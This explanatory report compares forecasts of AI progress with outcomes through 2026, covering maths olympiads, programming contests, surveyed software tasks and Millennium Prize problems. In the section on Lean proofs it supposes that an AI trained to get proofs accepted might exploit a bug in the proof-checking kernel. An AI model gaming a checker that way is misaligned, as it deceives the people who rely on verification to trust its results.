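The domain experts and the superforecasters both expected slower progress on all four questions, and the superforecasters were further off each time. By the measure that Christiano used for the bet, the domain experts gained between 1.1 and 1.9 bits on each question. Together, these gains come to about 6 bits, or odds of roughly 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. But the questions were not independent, so this total overstates the evidence.

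The same measure can be used to compare all the forecasts of gold by 2025. A forecaster's surprise, in bits, is −log₂(p), where p is the probability they gave to what happened, so each halving of p adds one bit. Unlike the Brier score, this measure clearly distinguishes small probabilities from one another.

| Forecast of gold by 2025 | Made in | Probability | Surprise in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
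| Manifold traders | Early 2022 | 40% | 1.3 |
| Yudkowsky | November 2021 | 16% | 2.6 |
| XPT domain experts | June to October 2022 | 8.6% | 3.5 |
| Christiano | November 2021 | 8% | 3.6 |
| XPT superforecasters | June to October 2022 | 2.3% | 5.4 |

The superforecasters gave the lowest probability, although they had information that Christiano and Yudkowsky lacked, because Google published Minerva's MATH result during the tournament. This may be because superforecasters assume that little will change before a deadline unless they have strong evidence otherwise. That assumption works on most questions, and it would have helped them elsewhere in this tournament.

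The superforecasters and the domain experts both expected too much progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast had been $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. In both AI and climate technology, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The experts' better results on AI may therefore come partly from a general tendency of specialists to expect a lot of progress in their own field.

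Across all 38 questions with known outcomes, these differences almost cancelled out. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

However, individual participants did not beat a simple rule that extended each quantity's current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not clearly beat the rule. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about slow-moving quantities whose trends continued. The rule would have been little use for forecasting olympiad gold, since no AI had yet won even a bronze medal. Forecasters who do no better than the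 rule across a whole tournament can therefore still add something on questions with no trend to extend, but the superforecasters did not do so on olympiad gold.

### The Putnam forecast

The AI researchers who answered ESPAI made forecasts about a different contest, the Putnam, which undergraduates in the United States and Canada take every year. In 2016, their median date for AI performing as well as the top entrants was 2051. In summer 2022, a new group of researchers, with some overlap, gave 2027. The Putnam date had moved 24 years earlier, but Alexander's comparison of the two rounds in *Through a Glass Darkly* found that the median change across all the milestones was a delay of three years.

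An olympiad medal does not settle when AI met this milestone, because the Putnam includes university mathematics and matching its top entrants is a higher standard than olympiad gold, which dozens of students win each year. But the ESPAI question concerns only when a task becomes feasible, so AI could meet the milestone without entering the Putnam. Six AI systems reportedly got full marks on the 2026 olympiad, so at least one leading laboratory could very likely have built a system good enough for the Putnam by then. If so, AI met the milestone by July 2026, about 25 years before the 2016 survey's median forecast and slightly before the 2022 survey's.

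The superforecasters' 2.3% also looks less excusable given the researchers' 2022 answer. That same summer, a large group of AI researchers gave AI about an even chance of matching the best Putnam entrants within five years. Anyone who believed that should have put the chance of olympiad gold within three years well above 2.3%.

### Stricter criteria

Forecasting questions differ in what they count as olympiad gold. Under the terms of Christiano's bet, as he clarified them on Manifold, proofs could be in formal or ordinary language, and partial solutions earned no credit. Developers could not adjust their system after seeing the problems, or make a hundred attempts and report the best. They could mark their own proofs if the marking looked defensible. OpenAI's result could therefore count without official graders, and Google's could count without the olympiad inspecting its model.

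If only formal proofs had counted, neither company's 2025 result would have qualified, because both models wrote in ordinary language. AlphaProof did write formal proofs, but its joint score with AlphaGeometry 2 was too low for gold, and the two systems took too long. The gold milestone would have come only when a formal system scored high enough within the time limit.

Requiring open-source code would have delayed the gold-medal date by about a year. The bet took its conditions from the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposed test for AI that also required developers to publish their system before the first day of the contest. Yudkowsky refused to include that requirement because it could make the forecast false even if the ability existed. A Metaculus question on olympiad gold has the same requirement. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a 2023 bet that used the Metaculus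 question's terms without that requirement.

The gold-level models of July 2025 were not open-source. By early December 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek, which publishes many of its models, had reported a result on the 2025 problems. The creator of the Manifold question *Will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on IMO before 2026?* said the result would probably count unless DeepSeek had used those problems to generate training questions. It would still fail a rule requiring the system to be public before the contest begins.

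Under that rule, the first success may have come in July 2026. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* describes a software company's test of eight models on that year's problems, in which graders marked the proofs without knowing which model wrote them. DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose weights anyone can download, scored 30, one point above the gold threshold, at a cost of 12 cents. This is a narrow pass in a company's own test, and it meets the rule only if DeepSeek had published the model before the contest opened.

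If AI had first reached gold in July 2026 instead of July 2025, the verdict on every forecast with a 2025 deadline would be reversed. The superforecasters, who gave gold a 2.3% chance by 2025, would have earned an almost perfect Brier score. But their view of AI progress would look hardly any better, because they would probably have given gold only a slightly higher chance by mid-2026 and so been nearly as surprised. The extra year would matter little for the 2016 Putnam forecast, which was off by about 25 years.

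The wording matters far more for forecasts made shortly before the event. The two Metaculus forecasts of mid-2025, one for a public language model and one for an open-source system, gave dates so close that they could count as early or late depending on whether one accepts DeepSeek's 2025 result or waits for the next olympiad.

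## Programming contests and software tasks

Programming contests resemble the mathematical olympiad, but a computer can mark the answers. Contestants write a program to solve each problem and submit it to a server, which runs it on hidden tests of correctness and speed. In 2022 and 2023 forecasters estimated when AI would reach the top of such contests. The AI researchers who answered ESPAI also made forecasts about more ordinary software tasks, such as building a website, which have no contest day or official judge.

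### From the middle of the field to first place

In early 2022 the strongest contest system, DeepMind's AlphaCode, finished slightly below the middle of the field. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) reports an average finish in the top 54.3% across ten recent contests on Codeforces, a website where thousands of people compete at once. For each problem, AlphaCode wrote up to a million programs, discarded those that failed the examples in the problem statement, grouped the rest by behaviour and submitted at most ten.

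Codeforces rates competitors much as chess does. In the standard chess formula, the chance that one competitor finishes ahead of another depends on the first one's lead in rating points, d:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A rating lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives ratings for the company's own models, based on simulations of contests held after the models' training data ended.

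| System | Codeforces rating | Share of competitors below it |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode (2022) | 1238 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11% |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62% |
| o1 | 1673 | 89% |
| o1-ioi, with a selection method | 2214 | 98% |
| o3, early version | 2724 | 99.8% |

The two laboratories calculated their percentiles separately, which is why a rating of 1258 has a lower percentile than a rating of 1238. AlphaCode's 72% is also better than its contest results because it compares AlphaCode with everyone who had competed in the previous six months. Li and colleagues suspected that stronger competitors enter more often, which would make the field in a typical contest stronger than that group.

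DeepMind built AlphaCode for programming contests, and OpenAI's general-purpose models did not match its rating until o1-preview in September 2024. Five months later, OpenAI reported a rating almost 1,500 points higher. A forecast extrapolated from general-purpose models in mid-2024 would have started from GPT-4o's rating of 808, which was lower than the ratings of nearly 90% of competitors.

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is the programming counterpart of the mathematical olympiad. In 2024 it had six problems worth 600 points in total, with partial credit for solving easier versions of each. OpenAI entered o1-ioi, a version of o1 with extra training on programming, under the same conditions as the students, with ten hours in total and up to 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 points, around the middle of the field. This was four points below the bronze medal threshold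 given in *Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025). Gold required about 360 points.

The system had written much better programs than the ones it submitted. When OpenAI relaxed the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362, just above the gold threshold. Under the original limit, submitting 50 randomly chosen programs per problem would have earned about 156 points, so OpenAI's selection method had added nearly 60. o1-ioi wrote test inputs, and OpenAI grouped the programs that gave the same outputs. OpenAI then ranked the groups by their test results and by a score from a trained model.

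OpenAI's next model, o3, did not use most of these methods. After the event, OpenAI ran it on the same six problems, generated 1,024 answers for each one and submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation. o3 scored 395.64 points, enough for a gold medal, under the same submission limit as the students. During training, it had learned to check its work, for example by writing a simple, slow program and comparing its outputs with those of its faster solution.

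Other models of the period did much worse on the 2024 problems. In *Humanity's Last Code Exam*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 138 and OpenAI's o4-mini scored 89, both well below bronze. Gemini won five bronze medals and one silver on other years' problems, though its first attempt at a problem seldom succeeded. A medal is therefore weak evidence of how often a model's first attempt succeeds, a distinction that matters for one of the forecasts below.

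OpenAI's system outperformed every human team at the 2025 World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the main programming contest for university students. In Baku on 4 September, 139 teams had five hours to solve 12 problems, with points only for complete solutions. The best human team solved 11 problems, and OpenAI's system solved all 12. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-5 and an experimental model both wrote solutions, and the experimental model chose which to submit. GPT-5 solved 11 of the problems, and the experimental model solved the hardest one on the ninth submission.

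*Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) reports that a version of Google's Gemini solved 10 problems, enough for second place among the university teams. Within half an hour, it worked out how to set a network of ducts to fill a group of reservoirs as fast as possible, a problem that no university team solved. Several copies of the model proposed solutions, tested them and revised them based on one another's attempts. Lin and Cheng also report gold-level results for a similar model on the 2023 and 2024 finals, so the result did not depend on one favourable set of problems.

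These systems' programs passed the same hidden tests as the students' programs, though the systems did not work in quite the same way as the students. An OpenAI researcher confirmed to Willison that the company's system could run its programs but had no internet access. The ICPC confirmed that Google's solutions were correct but did not examine the system that produced them.

### Forecasts of contest success

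None of the forecasts below concerned the ICPC, so there is no way to tell how early the September 2025 result was. The closest is a Metaculus question about informatics, *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (2022), which opened seven months after DeepMind announced AlphaCode. The final median date was 28 November 2025, and forecasters put half their probability between 1 March 2025 and 17 December 2026. Metaculus resolved the question as 3 February 2025, almost ten months before the median.

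The forecasters had thus given gold slightly less than a 25% chance of arriving so soon, a surprise of just over two bits. The XPT's domain experts had a larger surprise of 3.5 bits on gold in mathematics, but the two figures are not really comparable. Metaculus forecasters could revise their answers until the question resolved, and some may have taken account of o1-ioi's score in 2024, while the XPT experts had to look three years ahead. Only 42 people forecast the informatics question, too few for much confidence in the exact quartiles.

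The question resolved in February 2025, the month OpenAI published o3's score on the 2024 IOI problems. A retrospective test could count under the criteria, which required that the problems come from the most recent olympiad and be absent from the training data. The 2024 contest was still the most recent at the time. A sister question on the prediction market Manifold, *Will an AI win a gold medal on the IOI*, has the same criteria.

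Other rules would have changed the date, but it would still have been earlier than the median forecast. If 10,000 submissions per problem had been acceptable, o1-ioi would have reached gold in 2024. If the rules had required the 2025 contest, the date would have been a few months later than February. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) reports that by October 2025 several companies had claimed gold-level results at the IOI, often without disclosing their methods. Samadi and colleagues then reached gold on the 2025 problems using an OpenAI model that anyone can download. Even this result, the last and most reproducible, came about a month before the median date.

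Forecasters also predicted scores on APPS, a benchmark of programming problems whose hardest level consists of contest problems. In June 2023, Steinhardt's essay *What will GPT 2030 look like* reported that the median Metaculus forecast for reaching 80% was 2027. AlphaCode had scored 7.8%, and a newer system, Parsel, had scored 25.5%. Steinhardt thought a score of 80% would exceed all but the very best humans, and his own median forecast was that models would be superhuman at programming by 2030.

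Metaculus has what appears to be the same question, on when AI will solve over 80% of competition-level coding problems on its first try. It was still open after mid-October 2025, with a median forecast of 26 May 2027. The forecasts gave a 25% chance of this happening before 27 September 2025, which had already passed, so many forecasts were probably out of date.

The APPS question can resolve only if somebody runs the test and publishes the score, so the fact that it is still open does not show that AI would score below 80%. Laboratories have little reason to run a benchmark from 2021 when they can enter the ICPC instead. Steinhardt read the forecast as being about surpassing nearly all human programmers at contest problems. On that reading, AI met it in 2025, about two years before the median forecast. The contest results do not settle whether AI has reached 80% on the benchmark itself,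 because contests allow repeated submissions and the APPS question requires the first answer to be correct.

The APPS scores are also doubtful evidence of ability. Li and colleagues found that in existing datasets of contest problems, 30% to 60% of the programs that passed all the tests were wrong, because there were too few tests to catch the errors. At those rates, a system scoring 80% would have correctly solved only 32% to 56% of the problems. A better system would probably make fewer such errors, but the weak tests still make the 80% threshold easier to reach. By adding tests, Li and colleagues cut the share of passing programs that were wrong to 4% in their own dataset.

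APPS was also part of a bet that the researchers Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered in 2022. According to *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, they took even odds that no more than one of several AI milestones would arrive by 1 January 2026. One milestone was a score of 80% on the hardest APPS problems, and another was 90% on MATH. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, two years before the deadline. The odds covered the whole list, so they do not give either man's probability for the APPS milestone alone.

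Forecasters correctly expected that no AI would win a Codeforces contest in 2024. On Metaculus, 489 of them put the chance at 0.8% (RyanBeck, 2024, *Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024*). Winning is much harder than placing near the top. An early version of o3 outperformed 99.8% of competitors, but in a field of 5,000 it would still have finished behind about ten people on average.

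### The researchers' software tasks

ESPAI asked about software tasks with more practical content than a contest problem. In the 2023 round, about 250 researchers gave estimates for each task. These are the main requirements, as Grace and colleagues worded them, and the dates by which the researchers saw at least an even chance of success:

| Task | Wording | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Python | Write "concise, efficient, human-readable Python code to implement simple algorithms like quicksort" | 2026 (2016 survey) |
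| Fine-tuning | "download and finetune an existing open source LLM, without more input from humans" | 2028 or earlier (2023 survey) |
| Payment site | Build a website from scratch, "including the frontend, backend, and secure payment integration" | 2028 or earlier (2023 survey) |
| Security flaw | "find and patch a security flaw" in open-source software that more than 100,000 people use | 2033 or earlier (2023 survey) |

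The Python task was the first that AI could do. Levermore ruled that AI could do it by February 2023, but didn't assess when it first could. In 2021, OpenAI's Codex could write short Python programs from a description, and it powered GitHub's programming assistant Copilot. If Codex counts, AI met the milestone about five years after the survey, half the median forecast time. Drawing a straight line between the dates by which the researchers expected a 10% and a 50% chance of success gives a probability of about 21% by then, compared with 30% by early 2023.

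In the question, the system receives only a definition of a sorted list and several examples of quicksort at work, but the wording does not restrict what it may have learned beforehand. A strict reader could still object that Codex was trained on public code containing many copies of quicksort, so it may be recalling the algorithm instead of working it out from the examples. However, a rule against learning from code would also exclude most human programmers.

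The surveyed researchers' forecast for simple Python programming is weaker evidence of pessimism than it seems. In late 2023 they still put the task at 2025, and *The case for AGI by 2030* cites this date in arguing that experts have been too pessimistic. Some of them may have read the task strictly. The survey's method also contributed. Grace and colleagues kept every task from 2016, whether or not they thought AI had already done it, and fitted each person's answers with a probability curve that starts at zero on the day of the survey. Such a curve cannot represent the belief that a task is already feasible, so its median always lies in the future.

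### "Without more input from humans"

The AI must carry out the other three tasks "without more input from humans" once it has its instructions. The instructions are a set of specifications for the payment site, and a single sentence each for the security flaw and for fine-tuning (training an existing model further on chosen data). An engineer who corrects the AI halfway through would break the condition, but it is less clear whether a person may set up the computer, provide passwords or approve the result.

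Fine-tuning is the easiest of the three for an AI to do alone, because any improvement on a benchmark chosen in advance counts as success. The AI can run the benchmark itself and try again if the score falls. By February 2025 OpenAI had described models that write programs, run them and fix their errors without help. A leading laboratory could very likely have turned such a model into a system that passed within a year, and ESPAI's definition of "feasible" requires no more than that. On that basis AI met the milestone in early 2025, as much as nearly four years before the date researchers had forecast. The date would be later if the milestone required a published record of a complete run from a one-sentence prompt.

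The payment site is harder to judge because "secure" has no agreed test, and a site can appear to work while exposing its customers' card details. Taking real payments also requires an account in the name of a person or company. The account details are best treated as part of the specifications, because if providing them counted as further input, no AI could pass, however well it programmed.

A similar dispute arose over a forecast that AI would make a visual novel, a simple story-based game, from one paragraph of instructions. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that two AI models judged this probably achieved early, citing commercial games advertised as almost entirely AI-made. The forecaster suspected that most of those games involved more human input, through revisions, than a single paragraph. The same doubt applies to websites. People who sell software have good reason to fix the AI's mistakes,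 so the finished product doesn't show what the AI would have done without help.

For the security flaw, the condition that the AI work without human input matters most at the first step, finding the flaw. SWE-bench Verified, a well-established test of fixing known faults, contains 500 real software issues that people checked for fairness. The early version of o3 scored 22.8 points higher than o1 on this test. But each problem begins with a description of the fault, usually written by a person, so a high score shows that a model can patch flaws, not that it can find them. By 2026, AI agents were finding and patching flaws in open-source software, about seven years before the latest date consistent with the survey. Under a strict reading, the AI must also choose where to look and confirm that the flaw is real. If "patch" means that the fix reaches users, the maintainers have to accept it, and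 their approval is arguably human input too.

Because "feasible" is defined generously, all three tasks probably count as earlier than forecast as of late 2026. A very strict reader could still call the payment site unresolved.

### Contests compared with ordinary software work

The 2016 survey allows the fairest comparison because the same group of researchers forecast both contest and software milestones. For matching the best Putnam entrants, Levermore lists a 10% chance within 15 years, and AI very likely had that ability after ten. Linear interpolation from zero gives a probability of about 7% by then, or 3.9 bits of surprise. For writing simple Python, the surprise was 2.2 bits if AI first managed it in 2021, or 1.7 bits if in early 2023. The contest result was therefore more surprising relative to its forecast, but a comparison of one milestone of each kind is only suggestive.

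Comparing years alone would exaggerate the difference. The median date for the Putnam was 35 years away, so it could be wrong by decades, while a task with a median of 2028 in an October 2023 survey could arrive at most about five years early. Comparing probabilities is fairer. If the researchers' probability for the payment site rose steadily from zero to 50% by the end of 2028, they gave it about a 30% chance of happening by late 2026. Success by then would be a surprise of 1.7 bits, similar to the Python result. The informatics olympiad was only slightly more surprising, at just over two bits.

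One plausible reason AI has improved faster at contests than at practical projects is that contest solutions are easier to check. A contest problem comes with examples and a definite right answer, so a laboratory can train a model on thousands of attempts and reward the ones that pass. During the contest, the system can write many programs and test them before submitting. OpenAI also tested its models on HackerRank Astra, a set of 65 project-style tasks with no public tests, and o1 completed 64% on its first attempt.

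Forecasts have also overestimated progress on practical work. Epoch AI found that models scored lower on SWE-bench Verified in 2025 than forecasters had expected, although AI beat every university team at the ICPC that year.

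## Research mathematics and famous open problems

Unlike olympiad and contest problems, open problems in research mathematics have no known solution, and forecasters expected AI to need decades to find one. In the 2023 round of ESPAI, AI researchers gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. The Millennium Prize problems are seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. By the start of 2026, mathematicians had solved only one of them, the Poincaré conjecture. By the end of November 2026, AI had done much of the work of solving two more.

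### Four forecasts with different wording

ESPAI had two items on research mathematics. One, with a 27-year forecast, required AI to solve a single long-standing problem without further human input. The other required AI to routinely come up with theorems and prove them at the standard of the top journals. The researchers gave that an even chance of happening within 22 years.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has repeatedly collected forecasts from over 300 experts since 2025, used a looser criterion. AI could either solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help the people who solved it. In 2025 the panel gave this a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A straight line between the last two figures reaches 50% in about 2037.

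The Metaculus question *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) has the strictest wording. The AI must work independently on a Millennium Prize problem, and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal must publish the result.

| Forecast | What counts | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, 2023 | AI routinely generates and proves theorems fit for top journals | About 2045 |
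| ESPAI, 2023 | AI solves a long-standing problem without further human input | About 2050 |
| LEAP, 2025 | AI solves a Millennium Prize problem or substantially assists | About 2037 |
| Metaculus, mid-2026 | AI solves one independently and a peer-reviewed journal publishes it | December 2035 |

The strictest question had the earliest date, so who was forecasting mattered more than the wording. The Metaculus figure comes from only 17 people, who gave a 26.5% chance of success before 2030. In January 2025, when 14 people had answered, the median was December 2033 and the chance of success before 2030 was 39.3%. The median then moved two years further into the future, during a period in which AI won gold at the mathematical olympiad. The forecasters may have become less optimistic, but with so few of them, one or two new answers could also have caused the change.

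Other Metaculus questions covered the same problems without requiring AI to solve them. In November 2025, 61 forecasters gave a median date of September 2031 for the next Millennium Prize solution by anyone, with a 25% chance of one before October 2028. For a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, the median of 21 forecasters was December 2059. In *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, Metaculus users clearthis and Caracoa asked whether an AI would do so before July 2025, and 73 forecasters gave it a 1% chance. No AI succeeded by then, as the forecasters expected.

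### Two conjectures with counterexamples

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The conjecture concerns the maximum number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among n points on a flat surface. Erdős conjectured that this maximum grows only slightly faster than n, and more slowly than n^(1+ε) for any fixed ε above zero. The model proved that some arrangements have more pairs than that. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

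The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is that if a map's formulas are polynomials and its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant, then the map has an inverse whose formulas are also polynomials. The determinant measures how much the map stretches areas near each point. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has a determinant of 1 everywhere, and its inverse sends (x, y) to (x − y², y).

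Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that on 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that the company's model Claude Fable 5 had found. It refutes the conjecture in three or more dimensions but does not cover two dimensions. Anyone can check it by calculating the determinant of the map's Jacobian matrix and finding two points that the map sends to the same place. Mathematicians had done so by the next morning in London, according to *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026).

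Neither conjecture is a Millennium Prize problem, so these results did not affect the LEAP and Metaculus questions. Both were long-standing, so a generous judge could count the ESPAI item as achieved in May, though a stricter judge would want a problem as hard or as famous as the survey's example.

### What a Lean proof is

The two Millennium Prize results were too long for anyone to check overnight by hand, and mathematicians' confidence in them depends on Lean, the formal language that AlphaProof used at the 2024 olympiad. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a person or an AI writes the theorem and its proof as computer code, and a small program called the kernel checks each step against fixed rules. If the kernel accepts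 the proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, regardless of who wrote the proof or whether anyone understands it.

A Lean proof can prove the wrong theorem. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a version written for all natural numbers is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

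Buzzard recommends four questions about any AI-written Lean proof:

- Does the formal statement match the theorem in words?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove that exact statement?
- Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

The last is a real possibility, because Lean has had such a bug and an AI trained to get proofs accepted might find another.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law of motion to a fluid:

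∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f any outside force. The second equation means that the fluid cannot be compressed. The Millennium Prize problem is whether a three-dimensional fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. No real fluid can do that, so this "blowup" would mark a point where the equations stop describing fluids.

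On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up. In its paper, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inward, becoming longer and thinner as it speeds up, while the fluid's total energy stays finite. The hard part was finding a motion in which the terms of the equation grow without limit but cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth.

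The official problem lists four statements, and proving any one of them settles it. Statements A and B are that the fluid always stays smooth, and C and D are that it can break down. OpenAI's system proved C and D, which allow an outside force. Whether a fluid can break down without one is a separate question. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) lists work on that question, also done with heavy use of AI, by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes their proof as readable but incomplete.

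OpenAI had launched the effort on 1 September, using a model still in training. It gave the different statements to separate groups of AI agents, which could run programs, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, a released OpenAI model, then took another 17 hours to write and check a Lean version.

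The agents produced about 300 billion tokens across all the problems they tried, including 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) calculates that all 300 billion tokens would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The cost does not affect the ESPAI item, which concerns what a leading laboratory could do.

### The Riemann hypothesis

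The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which for large enough s is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and which mathematicians extend to almost all complex numbers s. The hypothesis is that every zero of this function has real part 1/2, apart from some well-understood exceptions. The zeros control how prime numbers are spread out. If the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to x never strays from a standard estimate by much more than the square root of x. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, notes that thousands of published results assume it.

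On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude. It also covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which play the same role for primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. He published the proof only as Lean code, in 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. He decided not to publish a prose version, which had passed 250,000 pages.

Within a day, dozens of people had compiled the code. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain Lean and its main library, certified the proof on all four of Buzzard's questions. The library already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Several kernels accepted the proof, including some written by other people in different programming languages. Two of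 the kernels come with a proof that they cannot accept a false theorem.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that six proof-checking kernels accepted the short version. The proof still has no complete, readable explanation. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, wrote a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it reduces the argument to 13 hypotheses and proves none of them outright. Alpöge has not yet mastered large parts of the proof.

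### How much human input there was

OpenAI's staff intervened several times after the Navier–Stokes agents had started. They had also given agents easier problems, including the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. In roughly 50 hours, about 100 agents proved that a fluid obeying the Euler equations can blow up with no outside force. The staff then moved agents from other Millennium Prize problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler result. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, used OpenAI's programming agent Codex to collect each group's best ideas, and shared those ideas among the groups. They also switched to a better-trained version of the model partway through.

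According to OpenAI, the follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results, so the staff managed the work without supplying the mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes "autonomous AI agents under their direction", which could support either view of whether the agents worked independently.

A priority dispute raises a further doubt about human input. Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on related problems for almost a year, using both Claude and Codex. They had taken up an approach from the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, according to Scientific American, and on 15 August they proved that the Euler equations can blow up under an outside force. OpenAI began its own effort after hearing a rumour, later traced by the company to the pair's work, that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. Buckmaster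 asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on the drafts the pair had put into Codex, and Willison quotes him as saying he got no answer. OpenAI stated that neither its staff nor its agents had seen the work. It could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but considered this unlikely.

The rumour affected OpenAI's decision to try the problem, but it contained no mathematics for the agents to use. If the model did train on the drafts, the result would be weaker evidence of what AI can discover from the published literature alone. Such training would probably not change the ESPAI verdict, because "further" human input most naturally means help people give after setting the problem. OpenAI also points out that the proofs differ significantly.

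The proof of the Riemann hypothesis clearly had human input. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a note in which Alpöge writes that he had the idea of combining two techniques that worked together in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem. Claude then got much further than he had. The proof is based on a method that Stepanov used for a version of the hypothesis about curves, in which polynomials vanish many times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this repeated vanishing. Claude's decisive suggestion was to imitate it with a long chain of "theta lifts", operations that carry information from one family of symmetric functions to another.

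| Event in 2026 | ESPAI: long-standing problem, no further human input | LEAP: Millennium Prize problem, substantial help counts | Metaculus: Millennium Prize problem, independent AI, journal publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance (May) | Arguable | No | No |
| Jacobian (July) | Arguable | No | No |
| Navier–Stokes (September) | Probably | Yes | Not yet published, and independence is arguable |
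| Riemann (November) | No | Yes | No, because Alpöge guided the work |

The LEAP forecast was settled in 2026, when AI substantially assisted with two Millennium Prize problems. The experts had given this outcome a probability of at most 10%, so the surprise was at least 3.3 bits. Their probabilities for 2027, 2030 and 2040 have Brier scores of 0.81, 0.64 and 0.16, but these should be counted as one error because the same event settled all three.

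The ESPAI item on long-standing problems is very likely settled too. The item concerns only feasibility, so it doesn't matter much that OpenAI's interventions literally count as further human input. A company that can already run 10,000 agents at once could easily automate moving agents to the most promising problem and passing notes between groups. OpenAI also mentions no steering for the Euler result, which answered a separate long-standing question. If the date is September 2026, AI met the milestone about 24 years before the median forecast. Assuming the probability rises in a straight line from zero at the time of the survey to 50% after 27 years, it would be about 5% by that date, which corresponds to 4.2 bits of surprise. That is more than the surprise of olympiad gold under the XPT specialists' forecast and less than under the superforecasters'.

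The Metaculus question is unresolved. It depends on whether a journal publishes a proof and on a ruling about whether the Navier–Stokes agents worked independently. According to Torres's summary, a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written one. The Lean proof is enough to establish the theorem, but a journal's referees would have to check the written argument separately, so publication could be slow. There is no paper to submit for the Riemann proof. If a journal publishes the Navier–Stokes proof before 2030 and the ruling is favourable, forecasters will have seen an outcome to which they gave 26.5% in mid-2026, a surprise of only 1.9 bits.

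None of the four forecasts requires anyone to receive the $1 million. OpenAI does not intend to claim it. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that the institute's process for judging solutions was deliberately slow.

### Theorems as a routine product

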